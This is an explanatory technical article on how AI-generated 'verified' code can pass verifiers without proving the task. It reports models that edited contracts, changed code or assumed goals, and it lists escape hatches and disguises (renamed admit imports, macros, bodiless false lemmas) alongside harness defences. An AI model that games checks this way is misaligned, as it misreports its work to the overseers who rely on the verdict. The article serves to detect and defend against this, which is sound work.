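# Vacuous specifications and proof escape hatches in AI-generated verified code

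## What a verifier's acceptance does and does not establish

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a machine can check, that a program meets a precise written statement of what it should do. A proof covers every input that the statement allows, whereas testing covers only a sample. Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra worked out much of the logic from the 1960s on, but the method stayed rare because people had to write the proofs themselves. Each line of code usually needs three to ten lines of proof, according to Tan (2026) in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. Engineers therefore kept verification for components where a bug would be very expensive. For example, *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Amazon Web Services rewrote and verified its authorization engine, which runs a billion times per second,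 in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

Language models now write the program and the proof together. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models thousands of formal specifications and asked, for each one, for code and a proof that the code meets it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean (a system that mathematicians also use). Models are therefore already producing a steady supply of results labelled "verified", and somebody has to decide which to accept. The label means that a tool processed a candidate (the program, specification and proof that a model submitted) and reported no errors, so its value depends on what the tool checked.

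### Contracts

The specification of a single routine usually takes the form of a contract. Its precondition states what callers must ensure before they call the routine, and its postcondition states what the routine guarantees when it returns. In Dafny the keywords are `requires` and `ensures`. For a method that sorts an array of integers in place, an honest contract looks like this:

```
predicate Sorted(a: array<int>)
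  reads a
{ forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j] }

method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures Sorted(a)
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
```

`Sorted` is true when no element is larger than a later one. The `modifies` line lets the method change the array. In the last line, `old` refers to the state before the method ran, and a multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repeats, so the line requires the output to contain exactly the elements of the input, each as many times as before. The method has no `requires` line because sorting should work on any array.

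It is easy to forget the multiset condition, which requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, with the same number of copies of each, because "put these in order" sounds like a complete description of sorting. A Princeton exercise by Appel (2013) teaches this. Students work with a sort whose contract requires only that the output be in order, and they upload a file named "sort-bogus.txt". The serious students then add the multiset condition and prove that as well.

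According to the Dafny reference manual, the verifier assumes the precondition of `Sort` when it checks the body, and must then establish the postcondition. A caller of `Sort` must establish the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition. The verifier does not re-examine the body of `Sort` at each call, which keeps large programs manageable but means that everything built on `Sort` inherits the weaknesses of its contract.

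### From annotated code to a formula

Dafny and Verus are auto-active verifiers: the user writes annotations in the program text, and an automatic solver does the proving. Bakšys and colleagues illustrate the input with a small method that returns the larger of two numbers. A close variant of it, with no precondition, reads:

```
method Max(x: int, y: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures x <= r && y <= r
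  ensures r == x || r == y
{
  if x < y { r := y; } else { r := x; }
}
```

Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and s for the body. Dafny translates all three into Boogie, an intermediate language made for verification. Boogie computes the weakest precondition, wp(s, Q), which is the necessary and sufficient condition on the starting state for s to finish in a state where Q holds. That leaves one formula to prove:

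P ⟹ wp(s, Q)

In words, if the assumptions hold at the start, the guarantee holds at the end.

For `Max`, the calculation works backwards from the postcondition Q. The first branch sets r to y, and replacing r with y throughout Q gives three conditions: x ≤ y, y ≤ y, and y equals x or y. Together these reduce to x ≤ y. The second branch gives y ≤ x in the same way. The method takes the first branch only when x < y and the second only when y ≤ x, so the required condition holds on each branch for any two integers. P is "true" here, so the implication holds. Dafny leaves this last step to the solver Z3, giving it the negation of the formula. If Z3 establishes that no values of x and y satisfy the negation, Dafny reports the method as verified.

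An implication is true whenever its left side is false. If the precondition P can never hold, no starting state can be a counterexample, so the verifier will accept any code in the body. Any other assumption in the file joins P on the left side, so one that can never hold has the same effect.

The verifier cannot work backwards through a loop that may run any number of times, so the programmer (or the model) supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) state in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* that the invariant must hold on entry, the loop body must maintain it, and it must imply the postcondition once the loop has ended.

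Suppose `Sort` uses selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and swaps it into position `i`. The main loop's invariant could state that the first `i` elements are in order, that none of them is larger than any of the remaining elements, and that the array still holds its original multiset. Before the first pass, `i` is 0, so the first two conditions hold because there are no such elements yet, and the third holds because nothing has moved. Each pass preserves the invariant because the element swapped into place is at least as large as those already placed and no larger than the rest, and swapping never changes the multiset. When `i` reaches the length of the array, the invariant implies both `Sorted(a)` and the multiset condition. The inner loop that searches for the smallest element needs its own invariant. Dafny also requires proof that the loops end, and for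 the main loop it is enough that `a.Length - i` decreases on every pass.

Invariants carry less risk than the rest of the specification because the verifier has to prove them, and a false invariant leads to a rejection. A person reviewing an accepted candidate can therefore mostly skip the invariants and read the contract. A more common problem is that the invariants are too weak, which, as Tan notes, can cause a correct program with a correct specification to fail verification. A rejection is therefore poor evidence of a bug.

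### Proof terms and kernels

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the user or the model constructs the proof explicitly and the system checks it step by step. Lean and Rocq treat a proposition as a type, roughly as "integer" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. Few people write such terms directly; most use tactics, which are commands that work on the current goal and build the term. In a minimal Lean example from Tan, the goal is to prove b = a from a hypothesis h that a = b. The tactic `exact h.symm` completes the proof by supplying the term `h.symm`, which is h with its sides exchanged and so has type b = a.

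The kernel decides whether the finished proof term is valid. In Lean, it does nothing except check proof terms. The Rocq manual calls the principle behind this design the de Bruijn criterion, which is to keep the code that everyone must trust small and clearly bounded, however complex the rest of the system becomes. As long as the kernel checks the term correctly, an accepted proof is valid even if a tactic is full of bugs or a language model wrote the whole proof script.

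In Dafny, the contract for the sorting example is attached to the method, whose body mixes code and proof hints. In Lean, `sort` would be a function on lists, and a separate theorem would state that for every list xs, `sort xs` is in order and is a permutation of xs. The theorem has its own proof, which can be long. Bakšys and colleagues compare the two styles on a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor greater than 1. An AI system's proof in Lean takes about twenty lines, while Dafny accepts the statement with an empty proof. Dafny accepted empty proofs for 95 of the 244 problems in their test set.

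Dafny is convenient, but it produces no proof object that a small independent checker could check. The translation, Boogie and Z3 are therefore all part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean. Nezamabadi and colleagues cite earlier work that found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. To address this, they built a formula generator and a compiler and proved both correct for a subset of Dafny that includes loops, arrays and recursive method calls.

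### The central limit

With either kind of tool, acceptance has the same meaning: the program satisfies the specification in the file, under the assumptions in the file.

Verification does not compare the specification with what anybody wanted. Lean's guide to validating proofs states that the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. The Dafny tutorial likewise says that the generated proof shows that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!" This caveat matters more when one model has produced the contract, the code and the proof in a single pass than when an engineer writes the contract for a sorting function they need.

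An accurate claim that code is "verified" can refer to very different properties. Dafny (2023) published a selection sort verified for the absence of runtime errors, such as reading past the end of the array. The code differs from the unverified version only by a `modifies` clause and one invariant. The guarantee against runtime errors is useful, but a method that left the array untouched would have it too. In the extreme case, the contract has no `ensures` clause. According to the Dafny manual, a missing clause counts as `ensures true`, which every program satisfies.

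Some of the assumptions are visible in the file, such as preconditions and axioms (statements accepted without proof that later proofs may use). Others lie outside it. A proof about a Lean program applies to the program as Lean's logic defines it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that anyone who extends the conclusion to the compiled program must also trust the compiler.

### Routes to an empty acceptance

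A verifier can therefore accept a candidate that establishes little or nothing about the job at hand. For the sorting method, a candidate can get there in any of these ways:

- The model changes the task, for instance by deleting the multiset line from the contract it received and proving what is left.
- It skips the proof by means of an escape hatch, a language construct that makes the verifier accept a fact without proof.
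- It assumes a contradiction, such as `requires a.Length < 0`, and since no array has a negative length, even an empty body passes.
- The contract was too weak to begin with: it contains only `Sorted(a)`, and a method that overwrites the whole array with zeros satisfies it.
- The program never terminates, which does no harm to a proof of partial correctness, the guarantee that the result is right if the program ever finishes.
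- The candidate exploits a bug in the checker, which then accepts something false.

Sometimes a model's trivial solution does everything the specification requires, and the fault is in the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their translated specifications by hand and found a handful with trivial solutions. In some cases the translation had lost a condition, and in others the human author had never fully captured the natural-language description.

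None of this requires an intention to deceive, or even knowledge of what the user wanted. Some developers now train models with the verifier's verdict as the reward. The training procedure samples many candidate programs, scores them, and makes the model more likely to produce programs like the high-scoring ones. If the contract requires only that the output be in order, a real sort and a function that returns an array of zeros get the same score. The function that returns zeros is far shorter and needs hardly any proof, so random variation is more likely to produce it, and once it appears, training reinforces it.

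Tan describes a programming task named Cowbell Packing, whose postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The model under training submitted `result := 0`, and Dafny verified it. In Tan's reading, the reward "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given" and had not malfunctioned. Tan looked closely at only five logged prompts, which is enough to show how this happens but not how often.

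Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, where the only danger is a mistake, from malicious ones, which go out of their way to mislead the user or exploit bugs. Their guide classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This seems the right standard for checking, even if it may be unfair about motive, because a training run that tries many thousands of candidates against a verifier can find the same gaps that an attacker would look for.

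## Checking that the model proved the statement it was given

A verifier checks the file the model returns and has no access to the file the model was given. A model can therefore replace the task with an easier one and prove that correctly, and the verifier will report success. Evaluators can detect this by keeping a copy of the original task and comparing it with the returned file. The comparison is easy, but several published checks have not compared enough of the file.

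### How a candidate changes the task

Suppose a user supplies the sorting contract with both of its `ensures` lines, and the model returns this:

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  requires Sorted(a)
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
{ }
```

The model has changed one word of the contract, which turns `Sorted(a)` from a postcondition into a precondition. Callers must now pass an array that is already sorted, and the method no longer has to sort it. The empty body leaves the array unchanged, so the multiset condition holds and Dafny accepts the method.

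Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up*, describe a model doing much the same in Verus by deleting the keyword `ensures`. Verus separates the conditions in a contract with commas, so without the keyword the postconditions became extra preconditions, and nothing remained to prove. Edits to the specification were the most common form of cheating they saw.

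A model can also keep the contract and change the program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to add invariants to a loop that starts with `b := a+1` and runs while `b < n`. The model proposed `a <= b <= n`, which is false on entry if `a` equals `n`, because `b` is then `n+1`. A correct invariant must allow for that case, and the reference solution adds a condition to do so. The model instead changed the first line to `b := a`, which made its invariant hold for a different program from the one it was given.

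Changes to helper definitions are easier to overlook. In the sorting example, the model could keep both `ensures` lines and change the body of the predicate `Sorted` to `true`. An empty method then passes again. If the helper appears in a precondition, the model could change its body to `false` instead. A binary search typically requires a sorted array, so after this change no array meets the precondition and the verifier accepts any code.

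In a proof assistant, the model can replace the theorem it was given with a weaker one. For example, it could prove that `sort xs` is in order only when `xs` has at most one element. That takes hardly any work, and the last line of the proof can look just like the last line of a proof of the original theorem.

In a complete program, some of these edits would cause errors elsewhere. For example, if a caller passed an unsorted array to `Sort`, the verifier could not prove the new precondition and would reject the caller. But many tasks consist of a single routine taken from a program without its callers, so these errors would not appear.

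### An early rule and what it left out

For *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024) collected 782 verified Dafny programs, removed the invariants and assertions, and asked models to put them back. They counted an attempt as a success only if Dafny verified the program, the model had preserved every `requires` and `ensures` statement, and it had not used either of two constructs that switch the proof off.

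This rule catches the altered contract above. As worded, it does not cover executable code or helper definitions, so both `b := a` and a redefined `Sorted` would count as successes. One of the benchmark's programs is a binary search whose precondition is `sorted(a)`, with `sorted` defined a few lines earlier in the same file. The prompt told models never to modify the given lines, but the stated rule does not enforce this. Banerjee and colleagues say the benchmark's checkers are ad hoc and miss corner cases.

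Later prompts are much more explicit. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 849 proof tasks from verified Rust systems such as operating systems and storage software. Its prompt forbids changes to existing contracts and executable code, and tells the model to run a checker on its output before finishing. A prompt like this probably reduces the number of alterations, and a checker that the model can run gives it a chance to undo accidental ones. Before accepting a result, someone still needs to compare the contracts and executable code with a copy that the model could not edit, after the model has finished.

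Reading the returned file is a poor way to check that the model proved the statement it was given, because few reviewers would notice one missing keyword in a long specification. The *VeruSAGE-Bench* tasks contain 498 lines of specification on average, and those from one project, a controller for the Kubernetes cluster manager, average 2,037.

### Splicing

The simplest defence is to have the model return only the proof. The harness (the program that hands out tasks and grades answers) then inserts that proof into its own copy of the file, which contains the original statement.

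Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, did this with tasks translated from TLA+, a language in which engineers describe distributed systems. Each task file has three regions:

- Region 1 holds 755 lines of general definitions and proof rules, identical in every task.
- Region 2 holds the problem: the system's states, its permitted steps, the property and the theorem to prove.
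- Region 3 is an empty proof function.

The model reads the whole file and returns region 3. The harness attaches it to the original regions 1 and 2 and runs Verus on the result. If Verus reports errors, the harness passes them to the model, which may try again, up to ten verification attempts in total. The harness never uses the model's copy of the theorem, so any changes the model made to it are discarded. The restriction does not seem to hinder legitimate proofs, since the two strongest models solved all 40 tasks in the evaluation set.

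Splicing works only when the proof is separate from the rest of the program. In Dafny, proof hints go inside loops and between statements, often at many points, and Banerjee and colleagues note that this makes them difficult to generate separately. Existing systems mostly ask the model to reproduce the whole program with the hints added, which lets it change other parts of the program.

When the model writes both the program and the proof, the harness cannot freeze the executable code, but it can still freeze the contract and every definition the contract uses. For `Sort`, it would take only the method's body from the model. It should also parse what it receives, because text that closes the body early can then declare other things. Strelbytska and colleagues still run further checks for cheating on every file that passes.

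### Comparing structure

When the model does return the whole file, the harness has to separate what the model was allowed to add from what it had to leave alone. Searching the text line by line is unreliable. *DafnyBench* used ad hoc methods to strip hints from its programs, and Banerjee and colleagues found that these had broken 70 of the 782 tasks. In one program, an invariant ran over three lines and the stripping removed only the first, leaving a fragment that did not compile. Repairing the tasks with a proper parser raised the share of programs their models verified by nearly four percentage points.

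*DafnyPro* uses the same parser to detect alterations. Its diff-checker extracts the annotations from the model's program and requires the remaining code to be identical to the original base program. This check runs before the verifier, and if an attempt fails it, the system skips verification and prompts the model for another. The change from `b := a+1` to `b := a` fails the check because neither line is an annotation.

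For Verus, the usual tool is lynette, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) built for *AutoVerus*, a system that generates proofs for Rust code. Verus programs contain ghost code, which only the verifier uses and the compiler removes. Lynette parses the original program and the model's version into syntax trees, which record a program's grammatical structure but not its layout. It erases the ghost code from both trees and checks that the same Rust program remains. This also erases the contracts, so lynette compares them separately.

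Strelbytska and colleagues, who extended lynette, report that it also compares function signatures and the bodies of specification functions. Comparing the bodies matters a great deal because a helper such as `Sorted` is a specification function in Verus, and a tool that compared only contracts and executable code would miss a change to its definition.

Di and colleagues' two-part algorithm uses hashes, which are short values computed from text. Different texts almost always have different hashes.

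The first part computes a fingerprint for a syntax tree. At a leaf, such as the name `a` or the number `0`, it hashes the text. At any other node, it hashes the node's type (such as a comparison or a function call) and appends each child's fingerprint.

The second part goes through the functions of the original program:

1. It looks for a function with the same name in the model's output, and rejects the output if there is none.
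2. It computes the fingerprints of the two specifications.
3. If they differ, it rejects the output. Otherwise it moves on to the next function.

If every function passes, the algorithm accepts. A Verus version of the altered sorting contract would fail at step 3, because `Sorted(a)` is now on a different branch of the tree. A contract that differed only in spacing would pass. The algorithm doesn't check functions that exist only in the model's output, so the model can add some.

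The printed algorithm joins fingerprints with a vertical bar, which has to mean concatenation. If a reimplementation used bitwise "or" instead, which is what the symbol means in many programming languages, `x <= y` and `y <= x` would get the same fingerprint because "or" ignores order. Each node would also turn more bits into ones, so after a dozen or so nodes nearly all 128 bits would be ones and almost any two contracts would match.

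A larger gap is that the printed algorithm compares only each function's specification, not its body, so it would accept both an edited program and a `Sorted` that always returns `true`. Di and colleagues may well have run other checks, but the algorithm alone would give roughly the same protection as the 2024 rule.

All these tools require the protected parts to stay the same. A looser rule that let the model strengthen postconditions would be unsafe, as the *VeruSAGE-Bench* tasks show. In each file, Verus proves only the target function and assumes the specifications of all the others. If the model strengthens the postcondition of an assumed lemma to `false`, the target follows at once. Weakening the target's postcondition makes the task easier too, so it is safer to forbid both changes. The check also rejects harmless rewording, such as `b >= a` for `a <= b`, but a model has no need to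 reword the task.

### Why additions must stay allowed

Forbidding every change outside the proof's own lines would be simpler, but many legitimate proofs would then fail. *AutoVerus* describes a task to verify a Rust function that returns the first n Fibonacci numbers, given that the nth one fits into a 32-bit integer. Verus reported that the addition inside the loop might overflow. Ruling this out requires knowing that the earlier numbers are no larger than the nth, which nothing in the file stated. The model wrote a new lemma that the sequence never decreases and used it in the loop. Its first proof of the lemma failed, but after several more rounds it found one that Verus accepted.

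Adding helper lemmas is ordinary practice. In the systems behind *VeruSAGE-Bench*, human experts used an average of 2.6 per task. Yang and colleagues also made a harder version of 460 tasks by removing those lemmas, so that models had to break up the proof themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 still proved 87% of these tasks, which would hardly have been possible if new lemmas had been banned.

The workable rule is the one Strelbytska and colleagues describe for lynette. The model may add new proof or specification items, but it may not delete anything or change anything that defines the problem. *DafnyPro* may be stricter. Its description mentions stripping invariants and assertions, and if it strips no other annotations, a new lemma would count as a change to the base program.

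Allowing the model to add code gives it other ways to pass without proving the statement it was given. A new lemma can carry a marker that makes Verus accept it without proof, so the harness has to inspect additions for escape hatches. In some languages, an addition can also change what the original lines mean.

### Same text, different meaning

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, gives a two-line example. The symbol `+` has no fixed meaning in Lean. Lean looks up the definition of addition for the type in question, and a file can supply its own definition. Rute's first line defines addition of natural numbers as multiplication. The second states the theorem `1 + 0 = 0`, which Lean proves by calculation, because 1 times 0 is 0.

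The theorem's text is exactly what a user might have asked for, and the file only adds a line above it. The file builds without errors and passes lean4checker, a tool that rechecks compiled proofs. The command that lists a proof's axioms also shows no problems. When the user asks Lean to print the theorem, the output is `1 + 0 = 0`. This statement is true under the file's own definition of `+`, so the kernel has no bug here. Rute worries that a model in training could find such a trick and use it repeatedly.

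A checker can catch this by comparing the statements after Lean has translated them into its internal language. A theorem's statement is a type, and in the translated type each symbol refers to a particular definition. The trusted copy refers to ordinary addition and Rute's version refers to the new one, so the two types differ even though they print alike. Rute proposed that an official tool should take a reference file and a candidate file, find the theorem of the same name in both, and check that the types match. Two volunteers had already written prototypes, Rob Lewis's autograder and a tool named SafeVerify. But Rute expected some trouble in practice, because Lean can translate the same statement into types that are equivalent but not identical.

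Lean now has an official tool for this, *Comparator*, which takes two files named Challenge and Solution. The user writes the theorem in Challenge, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The other party, who may be a model, writes the same theorem in Solution with a real proof. Comparator compiles both files and checks that the statements agree. It also checks every declaration that the statement uses, so the check fails if Solution defines a helper such as `Sorted` differently. Solution may contain any number of new lemmas. The tool also checks axioms, isolates the build, and reruns the proof through the kernel.

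These guarantees hold only if the Challenge file is the right one. The documentation warns users not to compile Solution beforehand, since compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which could change the statement in Challenge. A model working as an agent with access to a computer poses the same danger, because it can make any comparison succeed if it can edit the reference copy. In their longer-running pipeline, Strelbytska and colleagues gave the proving model, a reviewing model and the gatekeeper scripts separate accounts on the machine. Only the gatekeeper's account can merge a proof into the main branch, and the proving model has no direct access to the stored files.

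### When the given statement is wrong

Sometimes the original statement cannot be proved because whoever wrote it made a mistake or left out an assumption. A model that adds the missing assumption has done something useful, but the comparison will still reject its proof. Rejection is the right outcome, provided that the model has another way to report the problem.

Strelbytska and colleagues let the proving model declare that a property is false, and a second model then checks the argument. In one case the property was that a cluster of computers never has two leaders in the same term. The prover called it false and described a ten-step run that ended with two leaders. The second model retraced the run, found that the system's rules did not permit even the first step, and sent the task back. The prover then proved the property, but only because the protocol as written could hardly do anything.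 In a cluster of two or more computers, none could ever stand for election. The person who owns the specification should know about both the false alarm and the real defect, but would learn of neither if a model could quietly adjust the statement until it went through. Strelbytska and colleagues admit that it remains hard to tell when an added assumption is fair.

### Tasks that leave a definition open

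In the cases so far, the statement was complete and the model only had to leave it unchanged. Some tasks deliberately leave part of the statement blank for the model to fill in. A competition problem may ask for a number and a proof that it is correct. A programming task in Lean may supply the theorem about `sort` and ask the model to write `sort`. Lean's documentation calls these blanks definition holes.

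A harmless example from the documentation asks for a natural number `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`. A solver can answer 38, and any larger number would do equally well because the theorem states everything the user wanted.

It is different when the task is to settle a conjecture. The documentation uses the Riemann hypothesis, and with shorter names the challenge looks like this:

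```
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem settled : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

`Prop` is the type of propositions, and the double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false. The user wants the solver to replace the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and then prove the theorem, which would take a proof or a disproof of the hypothesis. But a solver can write this instead:

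```
def answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
theorem settled : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := Iff.rfl
```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and `Iff.rfl` proves any statement of that form. Comparator accepts the solution because the definition has the required name and type, the theorem matches the one in the challenge, and the proof is valid. Comparing the solution with the original can't reveal the cheating, because the original leaves the definition blank for the solver to fill in.

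The same trick works for many problems that require finding an answer. If the task is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a solver can define the answer as "the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100".

Programs can restate their specifications too. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss imagines homework that asks for a program which takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n. Rute points out that Lean has a function which returns the smallest number with a given property, as long as one can prove that such a number exists. The student can therefore hand in "the smallest prime greater than n", and it will run. A solver could also define `sort` as a search through all orderings of the list for one that is in order. This satisfies the theorem, but a list of 20 different elements has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Lean also allows definitions that pick an object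 using only a proof that one exists, and these cannot run. SafeVerify judges submissions to a site of programming challenges. Its author tries to exclude such definitions by banning certain keywords, and describes this as a hack.

Some tasks don't need the hole. For a conjecture, the user can state both it and its negation as ordinary theorems and accept a proof of either. If the answer is a number, the harness can require plain digits. Neither method works for programs, because no simple rule about form separates a usable `sort` from a useless one. Lean's documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a human, for every solution that fills in a definition. In practice, someone has to read the model's definition and decide whether it answers the question.

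## Finding constructs that let a proof be skipped

A model can leave the task unchanged and still prove nothing if it puts an escape hatch in the lemmas or lines of proof it is allowed to add. Finding these constructs requires a separate search.

### Why verifiers have escape hatches

Developers use escape hatches to sketch proofs. Someone verifying `Sort` might state a lemma that swapping two elements preserves the multiset, assume it, and check whether the main proof then works. They go on to prove the lemma only if it does, so they don't spend time proving one that doesn't help. According to Dafny's manual, the language allows lemmas, methods and loops without bodies so that programmers can write the bodies later.

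Other escape hatches are permanent. A program runs on hardware and calls libraries, and Strelbytska and colleagues point out that facts about these lie outside the verified code. For example, a program that asks the operating system to read a file needs a contract for that call. The verifier has no source code to check the contract against, so someone has to state it as a fact.

The verifier cannot distinguish a necessary statement about the outside world from a step the author found too hard to prove, and it treats both as true.

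### Sorting with one assumption

This version of the sorting method has the original contract, word for word:

```
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures Sorted(a)
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == old(multiset(a[..]))
{
  assume {:axiom} Sorted(a);
}
```

The body doesn't change the array, so the multiset condition holds. The `assume` line makes Dafny treat `Sorted(a)` as true from that point on, so Dafny accepts the method. A caller who passes 3, 1, 2 gets 3, 1, 2 back.

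The weakest preconditions of the two statements `assert` and `assume` show why this works:

wp(assert A, Q) = A ∧ Q

wp(assume A, Q) = A ⟹ Q

For an assertion, the solver must prove both A and Q, the condition that has to hold afterwards, while for an assumption it must prove Q only in the cases where A holds. Here Q consists of the two postconditions and A is one of them, so only the multiset condition is left to prove. If the line were `assume {:axiom} false`, A would imply any Q, so the line would "prove" any contract.

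An assumed fact may well be true. Di and colleagues show a Verus function that checks whether every number in a list is below a limit. It returns false if it meets a number that is too large, and true if it reaches the end of the list. The code is correct, but to prove this Verus needs a loop invariant stating that all the numbers so far are below the limit. The model left the invariant out and instead assumed, just before the final `true`, that every number in the list is below the limit, which is what it had to prove.

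*Assume Statements*, from the documentation for the Java verifier OpenJML, gives a similar example with a worse outcome. A method should return the position of a zero in an array, and an assumption replaces the missing description of its loop. The method verifies even though an array may contain no zero, in which case there is no correct position to return. The verifier's output looks as good for this program as for the correct one.

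### The main escape hatches by tool

Besides the tools discussed so far, the table covers F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. The last column describes default settings.

| Tool | Construct | Effect | Does the tool warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume P` | Treats P as true from that point on | Yes, unless written `assume {:axiom} P` |
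| Dafny | `{:axiom}` on a lemma, function or method | Accepts the postcondition without proof | No |
| Dafny | Lemma without a body | Accepts the lemma without proof | The compiler complains, the verifier does not |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Skips all checks of the routine | No |
| Dafny | `{:only}` on a routine | Skips the other routines in the file | Always |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` | Accepts a contract for code written outside Dafny | No |
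| Verus | `assume(P)` | Treats P as true from that point on | No |
| Verus | `admit()` | Accepts the current goal | No |
| Verus | `external_body` | Accepts a contract without checking the body | No |
| Verus | `axiom fn` | Accepts a lemma without proof | No |
| Lean | `sorry` | Stands in for any missing proof or definition | Yes |
| Lean | `axiom` | Adds a statement as an axiom | No |
| Rocq | `Admitted` | Ends an unfinished proof and keeps the statement as an axiom | No |
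| Rocq | `Axiom` | Adds a statement as an axiom | No |
| Rocq | `Unset Guard Checking` | Accepts recursive definitions without checking that they terminate | No |
| Isabelle | `sorry` | Stands in for a missing proof | Batch builds reject it |
| Isabelle | `oracle` | Accepts the answers of an outside procedure as theorems | No, but Isabelle keeps a record |
| F* | `assume`, `admit ()` | Accepts a fact, or the rest of a goal | Only with a reporting option |
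| Frama-C | `admit P` | Treats P as true at that point | No |
| Frama-C | `axiom` | Adds a statement as an axiom | No |
| Frama-C | Contract on a function without a body | Accepts the contract without proof | No |

Lean can also accept the result of running compiled code as a proof, as the section on axioms describes. Rocq's termination check matters for logic as well as for running programs, because a recursive definition that never terminates can serve as a "proof" of anything.

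Defaults change between versions, so the installed tool is worth testing before you rely on the last column. A simple test is to write a false lemma, close it with each construct in turn, and note the output and exit code.

Warnings catch only some skipped proofs. According to Dafny's release notes, *Releases*, builds that used to pass with warnings now fail unless they use the option `--allow-warnings`. A plain `assume` therefore makes an ordinary build fail, but adding `{:axiom}` to it removes the warning and the build passes. The attribute lets a developer confirm that an assumption is deliberate, but a model can add it too, so a harness that checks only the exit code will miss the `Sort` method above.

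The Dafny attributes `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}` both switch off proofs, but with `{:axiom}` Dafny still checks that the contract makes sense, for example that it never refers to an element beyond the end of an array. With `{:verify false}`, Dafny skips that check too, and the manual discourages its use. The `{:only}` attribute is meant for focusing on one routine during development. If a model attached it to a trivial method in the same file as `Sort`, Dafny would print a warning but would not verify `Sort`.

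### Why a list of banned words fails

The obvious way to search is to reject any file that contains a word from the table. In Dafny this misses a good deal. The manual allows a space after the colon in an attribute, so a search for `{:axiom}` does not find `{: axiom}`. Dafny is also introducing a second notation, in which the same attribute is `@Axiom` and `{:verify false}` becomes `@Verify(false)`. And this lemma contains no suspicious word at all:

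```
lemma AnyFact()
  ensures false
```

The lemma `AnyFact` has no body, so there is no proof to check. According to the manual, the verifier accepts such a lemma silently, and only the compiler reports the missing body. A harness that verifies files without compiling them would miss this. The model could then write `AnyFact();` as the entire body of `Sort`, and both postconditions would follow. Similarly, if a loop has no body, the verifier skips the proof that each pass maintains the invariant.

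Parsing the file solves the problem with spaces, but a parser-based search has to cover every form an assumption can take. The *Statements* chapter of Dafny's language manual describes the assignment `y :| assume y in Y`, which picks an element of the set Y and assumes without proof that Y has one. If Y is empty, the assumption is false. A tool that looks only for `assume` statements could miss this line because it is an assignment.

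Banning words also rejects valid solutions, such as one with a comment saying that the proof needs no `assume`, or one that calls `assume_init`, a Rust standard library function unrelated to proofs. The bigger problem is that many legitimate tasks already contain escape hatches when the model receives them.

The mathematics problems that Bakšys and colleagues translated into Dafny are an extreme case. Dafny has no built-in logarithm, so a file of definitions introduces one through an axiom. Among other things, this axiom makes the logarithm of x positive exactly when x is greater than 1. The file defines 81 items in this way, and a companion library originally contained 160 lemmas marked as axioms, such as the rule for changing the base of a logarithm. Every problem includes both files, so a checker that banned the word `axiom` in them would reject every solution. Program verification has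 the same difficulty, since the Rust tasks of Yang and colleagues also come with many contracts that are assumed without proof.

### Rejecting only what the model added

Strelbytska et al. and Di et al. use the same rule to get around this. The harness finds the trust markers (the words and attributes that introduce an escape hatch) in both the original task and the candidate, and rejects the candidate if it contains any that the original lacks. Assumptions already in the original task may stay.

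In the pipeline of Strelbytska and colleagues, this check complements lynette, the tool that compares the candidate's structure with the task. Lynette deliberately leaves proof bodies alone so that the model can prove lemmas in any way it likes, and it would therefore let `proof { admit(); }` through. The added check ignores comments and looks for four kinds of cheating:

- The model calls `admit()`, which accepts the current goal. To disguise this, it can import the function from Verus's standard library under another name, with `use vstd::pervasive::admit as shh;`, and then call `shh()`.
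- The model writes `assume(false)`, after which Verus can prove anything. The disguised version defines a macro `m` that expands to `assume(false)`, so that the proof itself contains only `m!()`.
- The model adds a lemma named `any_fact` with the postcondition `false`, an empty body and the marker `external_body`. Verus does not check the body, and any proof that calls the lemma succeeds.
- The model declares `axiom fn any_fact() ensures false;`, which has the same effect and needs no body.

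A renamed import or a macro can hide a call to `admit` or `assume`, but the original name still appears once, in the import or in the macro's definition. A search of the whole file would find it, while a search limited to proof blocks or to direct calls in the syntax tree would miss it. A strict harness could also reject all new macros and renamed imports, since few proofs need them.

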